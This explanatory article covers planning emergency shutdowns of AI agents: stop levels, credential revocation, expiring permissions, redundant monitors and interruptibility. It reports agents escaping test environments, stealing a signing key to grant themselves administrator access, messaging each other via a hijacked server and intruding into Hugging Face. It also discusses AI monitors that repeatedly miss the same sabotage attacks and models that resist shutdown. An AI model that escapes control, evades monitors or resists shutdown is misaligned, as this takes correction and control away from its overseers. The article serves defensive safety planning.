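# Emergency shutdown of AI systems: planning the halt and counting its costs

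## What an emergency shutdown is and why it is planned in advance

An emergency shutdown, or halt, of an AI system means quickly stopping some or all of its operation because it may be causing serious harm. An emergency shutdown procedure is the plan for doing this, which an organisation writes before anything has gone wrong. The plan specifies what staff will stop, on what evidence and on whose order, and who will take over the system's work.

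Emergency shutdown has become a practical concern because companies now let AI systems act. An error in a draft email to a supplier may do little harm, but an assistant that sends the email, edits customer records or pays invoices can do damage before anyone reads its output. Testing before release does not remove this risk. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described a model that often kept looking for ways around the limits of its environment, and concluded that evaluations need to be combined with the ability to intervene, pause or roll back. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to keep the means to "pull the plug" quickly on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. American lawmakers have proposed making such means compulsory.

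The popular name for an emergency shutdown mechanism is "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any mechanism that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to ongoing harm. The name suggests a single on/off switch, which leaves out most of what makes an emergency shutdown difficult.

### The parts of a deployed system

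The core of an AI system is the model, a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the file has the model. The file does nothing until servers with specialised chips load it and compute an output from each input, a step called inference. A company with many customers runs the same weights on many servers at once.

Ordinary software around the model turns its outputs into actions. When a model is instructed to send an email, it produces only a request, and the surrounding program, which holds the email account, sends the message. This agent software works in a loop, passing the model a task, executing the action that comes back, feeding in the result as new input and repeating. Its reach depends on its tools (a database, a command line, a payment interface) and on its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that other systems accept from it.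 In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) argues that because the program is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model produces.

The outermost part belongs to the customers, whose systems send work to the agent and wait for its results. Several parties may therefore own parts of one system. A hospital might rent an agent from one firm, which rents the model from another and the servers from a third. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to keep agent execution, supporting infrastructure and inference separate where possible. This separation also gives an operator more than one place to interrupt the system.

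Larkmoor, a fictional company, illustrates this arrangement; all figures about it are invented. It holds the weights of one model, runs the model on rented servers in two data centres, and rents out an agent built on it to three groups of customers. Twenty hospitals use the agent to assign beds, order laboratory tests and prepare prescriptions for a doctor to sign. A bank uses it to check outgoing payments for fraud and release those that pass. Some 150 software firms use it to write code, test it and install it on live servers. The agent has different tools and credentials for each group but the same weights, so a fault in the weights could affect a hospital and the bank on the same afternoon.

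### Halts, safe states and the two kinds of error

A full halt would cut off Larkmoor's agent everywhere. A partial halt cuts off only some users, tools, tasks or copies. For example, Larkmoor might remove the agent's power to release payments but let it keep assigning hospital beds. The stop path is the chain of people, software and hardware that carries a halt from decision to effect. A trigger is a signal or condition, listed in the plan, that starts a halt or a decision about whether to halt.

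Stopping an agent can interrupt in-flight actions, which are tasks it has begun but not finished, such as a software update that has reached half of a firm's servers. The stopped system is in a safe state when neither it nor anything that depends on it causes further harm. Stopping the model is not enough to reach a safe state, because hospital patients still need beds. The fallback is the older model, simpler program or human team that takes over the work. Larkmoor's hospitals could fall back on the nurses who used to assign beds, and the bank could use an older program that spots fraud with fixed rules.

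Two opposite errors are possible: a false halt, which is stopping the system when there was no danger, and a missed halt, which is failing to stop it when there was. Both are judged in hindsight, so people who stop a system on a reasonable alarm that later proves mistaken have made a false halt but not a bad decision. Their halt still has a side-effect cost, which is the harm or loss that the halt itself causes. Making halts easier generally leads to fewer missed halts but more false ones, and no plan avoids this tradeoff entirely.

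### From the escalator button to the chemical plant

Emergency stops on machines are much older than AI. Perez uses the red button beside an escalator as the simplest case, because the hazard is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping usually makes riders safer. Even there, people sometimes fail to press the button when they should, or press it when they shouldn't. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall.

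Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the accident the stop was meant to prevent. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and cutting the power may remove that control. Engineers therefore design the shutdown as a sequence and assign it to dedicated equipment called a safety instrumented system. When a sensor reading, such as pressure, passes a preset limit, the system operates the shutdown valves and brings the plant to a defined safe state. In a common configuration, a loss of power or signal also triggers the shutdown, so a broken wire stops the plant instead of leaving it unprotected. Ji and colleagues cite these systems as an established, standardised form of emergency shutdown.

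OpenAI has applied a similar principle to its research computers. In November 2026 it announced Control Room, a central service that must approve requests to its research models. Model output stops if Control Room goes down, according to the company's description as reported in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026).

The analogy with the plant has a limit, though. An engineer can measure pressure and calculate how much a vessel will bear, but nobody has a comparable way to measure much of the harm that an agent might do.

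### The case for deciding beforehand

The plainest reason to plan a shutdown in advance is that agents can act faster than people can review what they do. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises guidance that raises this danger, issued by the NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Perez imagines an agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than the owner can read the confirmations. The event would be over before people could settle who should act. British railways faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century and took the decision away from the driver. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a driver whose wheels set off a warning detonator on the track had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

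Once a system is in service, its revenue and users make it harder to shut down. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to stop a system and still find it hard to do, because it has no workable way of carrying on without it. Larkmoor's managers would be weighing the certainty of lost fees, calls from twenty hospitals and a quarrel with the bank against a harm that was only possible. They would weigh these better before an emergency than during one.

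It is also not obvious who should give the order. Perez observes that with agentic AI, the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of the system, and the person who notices the danger may have no authority. California addressed a similar problem after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Its refinery standard requires employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

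People may also be tempted to wait for one more check. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, control room alarms indicated high pressure at 2:51 in the morning. The operators attributed it to a familiar problem, a build-up of condensate that was mostly water. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, and its release killed four workers. Most alarms have a readily available innocent explanation, and a rule can limit how long people spend looking for it. For some of its research, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a warning is false.

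It is harder to show how much advance planning helps. Perez used two language models to code some 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal authority in cases of informational, economic and social harm, and mostly the technical capacity to stop in cases involving physical harm or agentic systems. Both take time to create, which supports planning. However, the 80 percent figure may overstate how often a stop is missing, because a catalogue of harms will contain few cases in which a quick stop prevented the harm.

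Pilots must abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, but they do so in only about 3 percent of cases, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project that Perez cites. These pilots had both the means and the authority to go around. A written commitment apparently does little unless something enforces it when the decision has to be made, and aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. There is a little hopeful evidence from Boston, where the transit authority ran a campaign after the death at Davis station reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, someone used the stop within about two minutes.

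### The case against a fixed rule

A shutdown rule written in advance covers only the situations its writers had in mind. On the evening of 5 July 2013, a fire broke out in the lead locomotive of a freight train carrying crude oil, parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters shut off the fuel and the electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. But that engine was supplying the air brakes, and the engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed forty-seven people. Shutting down a burning engine is usually right, but the instructions did not cover a train that needed its engine running to stay in place. A rule for halting an AI agent could likewise fail to cover a hospital that depends on the agent without anyone having noticed.

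Fixed triggers also miss problems that nobody thought to measure. Perez describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step would justify a halt. Attackers can also target the shutdown equipment itself. In 2017 investigators found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, and they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The Indian Express (2026) reports a similar worry that a software kill switch for AI would give hackers another way in. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio expects economic harm if a switch is "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards".

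These objections count against rigid thresholds and plans that allow only a full halt, but much less against building the means to stop, naming who may use them and preparing a fallback. Barlet's complaint amounts to a request for better planning, and the Lac-Mégantic disaster is a reason to find out what depends on a system before stopping it. The more defensible plan settles in advance who can order a stop, how they would do it and what the default is, but leaves the people on duty some choice over how much to stop.

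### Why one switch is not enough

Suppose Larkmoor has such a plan and someone gives the order. The same weights are running in two data centres, and The Indian Express notes that large data centres have backup systems to keep work going through an outage. Those systems can get in the way of a shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki write that redundancy can preserve essential services during a shutdown, but that additional copies of the hazardous process make it harder to interrupt. If the fault lay in the weights, a spare copy of Larkmoor's model would have the same fault and could not serve as a fallback.

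Larkmoor can at least find every copy of its model, because it has never given the weights away. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot get them back. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), these models trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months. A central switch would therefore not reach some very capable systems.

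Stopping the model does not stop the software around it either. When someone halts a job through Control Room, the service marks the job's identifier as stopped and the inference engine refuses its next request, but the job's own code keeps running and can keep sending requests. The block takes up to 35 seconds to work, ETV Bharat reports, because the system caches recent permissions to handle the volume of traffic. Meanwhile, if the code still has valid credentials, it could carry out steps that the model has already supplied.

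An agent's earlier actions can also keep having effects after it is shut down. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so somebody has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Likewise, preventing further changes to customer records does not correct the changes already made. Larkmoor's screens could correctly show every copy of the model idle while the bank's systems were still processing what the agent had sent them a minute earlier.

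The people who can close off each of these routes may work for different organisations and not know of one another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion from its own side without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, as Perez recounts.

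## Choosing what to stop and building the means to stop it

No single switch reaches every part of a deployed AI system, so whoever orders a halt has to choose where to act. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise and colleagues list what that person needs to know: the source of the incident, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. An organisation can settle much of this beforehand. Larkmoor cannot know which fault it will face, but it can list every place where someone could interrupt its agent and keep a working phone number for whoever controls each one.

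### The levels at which a halt can act

Feldgoise and colleagues divide an AI system into levels, from the chips and buildings that run a model up to the software and network connections through which it acts. Each level has at least one "owner", meaning someone with the technical control to intervene there, who may not be the company that developed or owns the technology. Interventions within a level can be narrow or broad. A network owner can block a single address or cut the connections between many, and a hardware owner can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

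Commercial products can already halt AI systems at several of the software levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session (one continuous exchange with the agent), an agent or a company's whole account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios mentions no independent test of that claim.

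At Larkmoor, the levels might look like this, with "host" standing for the firm that rents out the servers.

| Level | Who can act | Narrow halt | Broad halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Larkmoor | Refuse one draft prescription | Refuse all prescription requests |
| Session | Larkmoor | End one programmer's session | End every open session |
| Account | Larkmoor | Suspend one software firm | Suspend all 150 firms |
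| Tool | Larkmoor or the customer | Disable payment release | Disable every tool, leaving only text answers |
| Credential | Whoever issued it, often the customer | Revoke access to one database | Revoke all the agent's access |
| Model | Larkmoor | Withdraw the latest version | Withdraw every version |
| Network | Larkmoor, the host or the customer | Block one outside address | Block all traffic in and out |
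| Chip | Host | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect every chip Larkmoor rents |
| Data centre | Host | Cut power to one room | Cut power to the building, including other companies' servers |

The measures near the top of the table can be targeted more precisely. Revoking the credential that releases payments affects only the bank. Disconnecting a chip interrupts whichever customers' requests are running on it, and the system may send their next requests to another chip. But the more precise measures depend on software that a fault or an intruder may have altered, while cutting the power works whatever state the software is in. Larkmoor's plan needs both kinds, and its contract with the host should specify how quickly the host will act.

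Different incidents also call for different levels. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a malicious customer of a commercial model with an agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge. The provider can shut out the customer by blocking an address or restricting access. Stopping the escaped agent may require several broad measures at once, and those responsible for the measures would have to coordinate.

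Stopping too little can leave the cause of the problem running. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI found that agents under test had taken control of an internal server that supplied them with software packages. According to the company's technical report, it took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, but did not withdraw the models. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another route through the server to the internet, and the intrusion into Hugging Face followed. The managers responding did not yet realise that the agents had been using the server to pass messages to one another, which may explain why repairing it seemed enough.

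A partial halt also depends on what the operator has recorded about its users and their tasks. Perez recounts that when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. Similarly, Larkmoor could stop prescriptions and keep assigning beds only if its software already labels each request by task. Adding the label during an emergency would mean changing software while everyone is relying on it.

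### From throttling to a full stop

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave an early list of measures short of a full shutdown. They wanted developers to have less drastic options, partly so that fear of breaking customers' products would not stop developers from acting as a precaution.

The list has five groups. A developer can restrict users, by blocking particular people or cutting off everyone except approved customers. It can limit how often people use the model, for instance by capping prompts per hour. It can reduce what the model can do, by filtering dangerous outputs, resetting sessions or preventing the model from assigning itself new sub-goals. It can restrict uses, by barring high-stakes applications or removing tools such as web browsing. The last group is shutdown, which ranges from withdrawing the model from the market to cutting the power or destroying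 the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues call this a toolbox and expect developers to combine the measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets out four steps of increasing severity for agents. Throttling slows the agent down, pausing freezes it with its work intact, isolation cuts it off from other systems, and termination ends the program. The Consensus also recommends that developers provide a way to redirect an agent mid-task without ending the whole workflow. The organisation deploying the agent decides how serious an anomaly must be to justify each step.

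A throttle suits harm that grows with the number of actions a system takes. Suppose Larkmoor's agent releases 6,000 payments an hour for the bank and a fault sends one in a thousand to the wrong account. Capping the agent at 600 payments an hour cuts the errors from six an hour to about one every 100 minutes, but adds 5,400 payments an hour to a queue. The cap would do little if a single faulty action could be catastrophic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest rate limits to slow the production of misinformation, and output filters to block designs for biological or chemical weapons, where one answer may be enough to cause the harm.

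A measure that looks mild to the developer may seriously disrupt customers. Reducing how much text a model can take in leaves it running, but O'Brien and colleagues note that this would invalidate every prompt longer than the new limit. A Larkmoor hospital that sends long patient records might lose the agent entirely, while another hospital might notice no change.

Sometimes the right response is to skip most of the intermediate steps. In one of the fictional scenarios in *Deployment Corrections*, attackers use a leaked model to defeat the filters on another company's model. The company considers keeping access for approved customers but withdraws the model from everyone, because the attackers could break into the approved accounts. In another scenario, an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential users when a model starts giving unrelated answers. The fault continues to affect about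 15 percent of those users' requests. Staff study those requests, conclude that there has been a hack, and shut the model down completely before they know the cause. Later tests show that the model itself had been hijacking other people's requests to gain computing power. The partial halt gives staff the evidence for the full one, but the essential users keep receiving bad answers in the meantime.

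### What remains possible once weights are public

Most of these measures work because every request passes through servers that the developer controls. Someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can run them on other machines, without the developer's filters or limits. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because they consider the restrictions largely unenforceable for such models.

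Only other organisations can still stop such a model. Most large deployments run in data centres belonging to cloud companies, partly because big models need more memory than a single chip provides. These companies know who is renting their chips and can turn the chips off. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check the identity of higher-risk customers, such as new ones who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months, and that police have a direct line to the companies. But a cloud company can act only after someone has traced the harm to its servers, which may take forensic work.

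Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider what authorities could do about a rogue AI system, meaning one running outside anyone's control. Authorities would first try to find the hardware, perhaps from its network address. They could also make it harder for the system to gain resources by requiring cloud companies, online banks and freelance work platforms to verify that their customers are real people. Shutting down the system would be relatively straightforward if it had spread to only a few data centres.

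Copies on personal computers would be much harder to stop. Barnett and colleagues judge that finding them all could be effectively impossible, and they do not know whether any technical measure would shut down a system that had spread that widely. They list last resorts for research, including switching off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. Either would do great damage, and a copy on a disconnected disk would survive the power cut.

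Targeted organisations can still protect themselves, as Hugging Face did when it stopped an intrusion whose source it did not know. A bank can revoke an unknown agent's credentials even if nobody controls the weights, but this protects only that bank. Publishing weights therefore permanently gives up most of the options for halting a model, and a developer has to decide whether to publish before anyone knows if a halt will be needed.

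### A halt from order to confirmation

Suppose Larkmoor's staff discover that the agent has begun copying passwords from software firms' systems to an outside address. They find no sign of trouble at the hospitals or the bank, so they decide to halt the agent for all 150 software firms and watch the other customers closely.

They first refuse new work by setting the gateway, the program that receives all requests, to reject anything from the software firms. They do this before killing the running tasks because customers' systems often resubmit failed tasks automatically, and many would start again if the gateway were still open. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI took the equivalent step with the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face intrusion. It changed the evaluation so that it could not run and removed it from the index of available evaluations.

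Next they stop the work already running. TechTarget, a trade publication, distinguishes between a quarantine and a hard stop. A quarantine suspends a session or a queue of transactions so that staff can resume it later, while a hard stop terminates running programs and connections. A quarantine is safer for half-finished tasks, but Larkmoor chooses the hard stop here because every further second may expose another password.

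The agent may have passed parts of its work to other agents, which would keep running after the original stopped. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that interrupting such work requires reliable tracking of every sub-process and delegated task. Larkmoor needs to build that record before the halt, because a stopped agent cannot supply it.

Revoking credentials cuts off programs that staff have missed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual system in which cancelling one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those held by the agent's sub-agents. One way to build this is to have each receiving system trace a credential back to the original before accepting a request. If the original is no longer valid, the system rejects the request, whether or not the agent cooperates.

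Revocation has two gaps. It does not cancel credentials the agent obtained elsewhere. OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face users' credentials that they had found exposed on the internet, and Hugging Face had to replace them. Revocation also does not help if the agent can create new credentials. On 19 July some of OpenAI's agents recovered a stolen signing key, the secret code a server uses to mark credentials as genuine, and issued themselves a new administrator's pass. Larkmoor should therefore replace its signing keys as well as cancelling the credentials made with them.

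Cutting network access is cruder, but it also prevents the remote use of credentials nobody knows about. OpenAI initially denied all outbound connections from the affected research environment. Larkmoor would do the same for the servers running its coding agent, but it has to exempt a separate connection so that staff can still send commands and collect records.

The next step is to search for remaining copies, which can take far longer than the first steps. OpenAI began containing the incident on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family responsible, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and inference for the main research model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family. This checkpoint had been receiving little traffic, and a search for heavy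 users of computing power would tend to miss such a copy. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping a record of where a model runs, who can use it and which partners hold its weights. Larkmoor's record would need to cover backups and engineers' experiments as well as its two data centres.

Staff also have to preserve the weights and logs so that investigators can work out what happened. This has to begin before anyone wipes a server, since some evidence exists only in the memory of a running machine. OpenAI's responders preserved files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. The files included Hugging Face credentials, which led the responders to contact Hugging Face and connect the two incidents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI quarantined the weights by moving the saved versions into restricted storage, removing the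 available copies from their original locations and beginning to change the keys that protected them. Destroying the weights at once would have prevented their reuse but made it harder to study why the model behaved as it did.

Finally, staff confirm that the activity has stopped. A message that a command succeeded is weak evidence, because a command can run without stopping the activity. Larkmoor could check whether the chips are still busy, and whether anything is trying to reach the outside address or has tried to log in with a cancelled credential. It should also ask the software firms what their own records contain. OpenAI could not have learned from its own logs alone that Hugging Face's investigators had found OpenAI's server name in their evidence. An operator can never prove that no copy is running anywhere, so the plan should state which checks are enough to declare the halt complete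 and how long staff will keep watching afterwards.

Someone also has to reverse what the agent has already done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns this task to whoever controls the environment where the agent acted, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. In Larkmoor's case, the software firms have to change the stolen passwords, and Larkmoor has to tell them which ones.

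### Permissions that expire unless renewed

A stop command may not reach an agent because a network link is down or an intruder has blocked it. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the agent permission to work that expires after a short time unless a separate service renews it. To stop the agent, staff tell the service to refuse renewal, and the permission then expires even if no message reaches the agent.

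A longer permission slows the halt but lets the system tolerate longer faults. Suppose Larkmoor's credentials last ten minutes and the agent renews them every two. When the service starts refusing renewals, each credential has between eight and ten minutes left, so the halt takes up to ten minutes. The agent can also keep running through an eight-minute breakdown of the renewal service. If Larkmoor shortened the credentials to 60 seconds and the agent renewed them every ten seconds, the halt would take at most a minute, but a breakdown longer than 50 seconds would begin cutting off customers. In general, with a permission of length L renewed every r, the slowest halt takes L and the system can keep running through a breakdown of at least L − r.

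Permissions can last for different lengths of time depending on the task. Larkmoor could let the permission to release payments expire after one minute and the permission to assign beds after an hour, because a wrong payment is harder to reverse than a wrong bed assignment, and an interruption to bed assignment would harm hospitals more. It could also send a direct stop command, which would normally work within seconds, and rely on expiry only if the command failed. TechTarget recommends sending such commands directly to the agent's software, which is faster than having the software check for them at intervals. It also recommends that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode when it loses contact with the system that controls it.

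Some researchers would extend the idea to hardware. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid operating licence. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a scheme in which a small additional processor would hold the licence. A regulator might have to renew the licence periodically, and the chip could disable itself if someone tampered with it. This would work against a copy of a model whose location nobody knew, if the copy was running on licensed chips, but it would not affect chips already sold without the feature.

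In 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-based monitoring and restriction their lowest rating for technological readiness, which they reserve for measures without even working prototypes, and gave data-centre controls their highest. The Center for a New American Security was more optimistic about the chips. According to Axios, it held that versions of the technology already exist but need hardening against sophisticated circumvention, and that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate. For the next few years, an operator can count on being able to shut down its own data centre, but probably not on being able to remotely disable chips in someone else's.

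### A stop path that the agent and attackers cannot reach

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges. A separate program that closes the agent's connections meets this standard, but an instruction in the agent's prompt to stop when asked does not, because it works only if the model follows it.

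A program for stopping agents may be separate from their software but still run on servers they can take over. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to a cluster, a group of servers managed together, in the company's research environment. If the program for stopping agents had depended on that cluster, they could have disabled it. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a hardware design called NVIDIA Sentry, which monitors agents from a trust domain separate from the host server, so an agent that takes over the server should not also gain control of the monitor. NVIDIA says the design can detect an agent trying to leave its boundary and quarantine it within milliseconds, but quarantining an agent on one server does not stop work it has already started elsewhere.

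OpenAI concluded from the incident that organisations should use several independent controls for each security purpose and assume that models may attack those controls. Larkmoor could apply this by running the stop service on another company's servers, with separate passwords and a separate connection to the host. Staff would also need a way to phone one another in case the fault or the halt disabled the company's messaging system.

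An outside attacker might want to block a halt or to cause one. Someone who could forge Larkmoor's stop command could shut down the agent at twenty hospitals and demand money to leave it running. HotHardware makes a similar point about chips, saying that built-in switches could become an attractive target for hackers. Requiring three managers to approve every halt would make an order very difficult to forge, but it might delay a genuine one while somebody looked for the third manager.

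Larkmoor could settle this by requiring more approval for broader halts. One engineer on duty could pause payments or suspend a software firm, but cutting off all the hospitals would require two people with separate physical keys. Each command could carry a digital signature and a serial number, so that an attacker could not forge a command or resend an old one. Restarting should require different permissions from stopping. Otherwise, an intruder who stole one engineer's access could reverse the halt seconds after it took effect.

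### One channel, either of two, or two of three

Even a well-protected stop path may be broken when someone needs it. Engineers call the chance of this the probability of failure on demand. They often reduce it by installing several channels, each made up of a detector and the connection that carries its signal. Duplicate channels give more chances to catch a real danger but also to raise a false alarm, and the effect depends on how many must agree to trigger a stop.

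Suppose each channel has λ hidden failures a year. A hidden failure is one that nobody notices until a test or an emergency, such as a monitor losing access to the agent's records. Staff test each channel every T years and immediately repair any failures they find. The chance that a channel has failed t years after a test is about λt. This rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is λT/2. With 0.1 failures a year and a yearly test, a single channel fails to work about 5 percent of the times it is needed.

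If Larkmoor installs two channels and halts the agent when either gives the signal, the arrangement fails only when both channels have failed. The chance of this at time t is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3, or 0.33 percent, over the interval between tests. If Larkmoor installs three channels and requires a signal from any two, the arrangement fails when at least two are broken. There are three possible pairs, so the chance at time t is about 3(λt)² and the average is (λT)², or 1 percent. These approximations slightly overstate the risk. If failures occur at a constant rate, the exact averages are 4.8 percent for one channel, 0.31 percent for two and 0.88 percent for three.

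To estimate false halts, suppose each channel gives s false signals a year and each signal lasts d years before someone clears it. A single channel then causes s false halts a year, and either-of-two causes about 2s. Under two-of-three, a false halt occurs only if a second channel gives a false signal before the first is cleared. The three channels together start 3s false signals a year, and the chance that either of the other two channels gives one during the time d is about 2sd, so two-of-three causes about 6s²d false halts a year. The table uses 0.5 false signals a year per channel, each lasting one day.

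| Arrangement | Failure on demand | With λ = 0.1, T = 1 | False halts a year | With s = 0.5, d = 1/365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λT/2 | 5% | s | 0.5 |
| Either of two | (λT)²/3 | 0.33% | 2s | 1 |
| Two of three | (λT)² | 1% | 6s²d | 0.004 |

Two-of-three therefore produces a false halt about once in 240 years, compared with once a year for either-of-two, but is three times as likely to fail when needed. Dropping the third channel and requiring the other two to agree would be a poor way to save its cost. False halts would be rarer still, at about 0.001 a year, but either broken channel would prevent a halt, so the probability of failure on demand would rise to λT, or 10 percent.

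How much the difference matters depends on how often real emergencies occur. If Larkmoor expected one every two years, two-of-three would miss 0.005 emergencies a year and either-of-two about 0.0017. Choosing either-of-two would therefore cause about 300 extra false halts for each missed halt it prevented. That might be worthwhile where a missed halt could kill people and a false one delays some software updates, but it would be hard to justify where each false halt disrupts twenty hospitals.

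### Shared causes of failure

These figures assume that the channels fail independently, but channels often don't. One faulty update or an expired shared password could disable all of Larkmoor's monitors on the same night. Engineers commonly use β for the share of failures that affect every channel at once. Either-of-two then fails on about ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 of demands. Adding more channels does not reduce the second term, which is β times the failure probability of a single channel.

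If one failure in ten is shared (β = 0.1), the probability of failure on demand rises from 0.33 to about 0.77 percent for either-of-two, and from 1 to about 1.3 percent for two-of-three. If a tenth of the false signals are also shared, false halts under two-of-three increase far more, from 0.004 to about 0.05 a year, or from one in 240 years to one in 19, because a shared false signal supplies both of the votes needed for a halt. Improving the three channels separately would hardly change this.

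There is some evidence that AI monitors share failures much more. Axios reports results from Anthropic, which uses AI to watch for sabotage by its models. In ten trials on 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring caught eight attacks every time and never caught twenty others. These figures imply an overall detection rate of at least 23 percent. Even at that minimum, independent trials would have left only about three attacks undetected in all ten. The same attacks evidently escaped the monitor each time, so three copies of it voting together would protect little better than one.

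Larkmoor would do better to use channels that work differently from one another. One could be an AI monitor that reads the agent's actions, another a simple program that counts payments and outgoing connections, and a third an alarm operated by the customers. An attacker who misled the AI monitor with a carefully worded request would still have to keep the counts normal. The formulas are less useful here because they describe accidental failures, whereas an attacker will look for whatever the channels have in common.

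Redundant detectors also don't make the rest of the stop path more reliable. Suppose Larkmoor's two-of-three arrangement fails on 1 percent of demands, and every halt relies on one credential service that fails on 5 percent. The whole path then fails on about 6 percent of demands, and perfect detectors would only lower that to 5 percent. If the host could also cut the agent's network connection, independently and as reliably as the credential service, both methods would fail together on about 0.33 percent of demands and the whole path on about 1.3 percent. A second way to cut the agent off would help Larkmoor far more than a fourth detector.

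## Making the AI system accept interruption

A stop path that an agent cannot reach should work whether or not the agent cooperates. But its designers may overlook a weakness, so operators are safer if the agent has no reason to look for one. Interruptibility means that people can stop a system without it resisting or learning to avoid the next stop. Researchers have proposed several ways to build this into an agent's goals or training, but each depends on conditions that a company like Larkmoor could not be sure of meeting.

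### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

An AI system can have a reason to keep running even without a survival instinct. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine whose objective is to fetch coffee. The machine will fail if someone switches it off before it finishes, so if it is intelligent enough to work this out, it has a reason to disable the switch. The same reasoning applies to almost any definite objective.

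Suppose Larkmoor's agent aimed only to install as many software updates as possible. It estimates that it will install 100 today if it keeps running and 40 if staff halt it, and that the chance of a halt is 10 percent. Preventing the halt would add six updates to its expected total, so the agent would come out ahead if doing so meant giving up fewer than six updates.

The agent would also have a reason to stop staff from changing its goal, because a version with a different goal would install fewer updates. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that it is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button, but difficult once a system is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating the staff or building another agent that has no button.

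This argument describes an ideal planner with one fixed goal, and today's language models may not fit that description. As Conitzer notes, a goal in a prompt is only one of the things that shape a model's output, so the theory doesn't settle how a given model will behave. He cites experiments in which game-playing programs, trained to seek unfamiliar situations, learned to avoid dying simply because it sent them back to the start, which had become too familiar. Some AI models have also interfered with shutdown in laboratory tests.

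Soares and colleagues think that penalising the system for resisting interruption is the wrong approach, because a penalty leaves the original reason to resist in place and encourages the system to look for tactics that the penalty's wording does not cover. They would rather build a system that never has a reason to resist.

### Learning from interruptions

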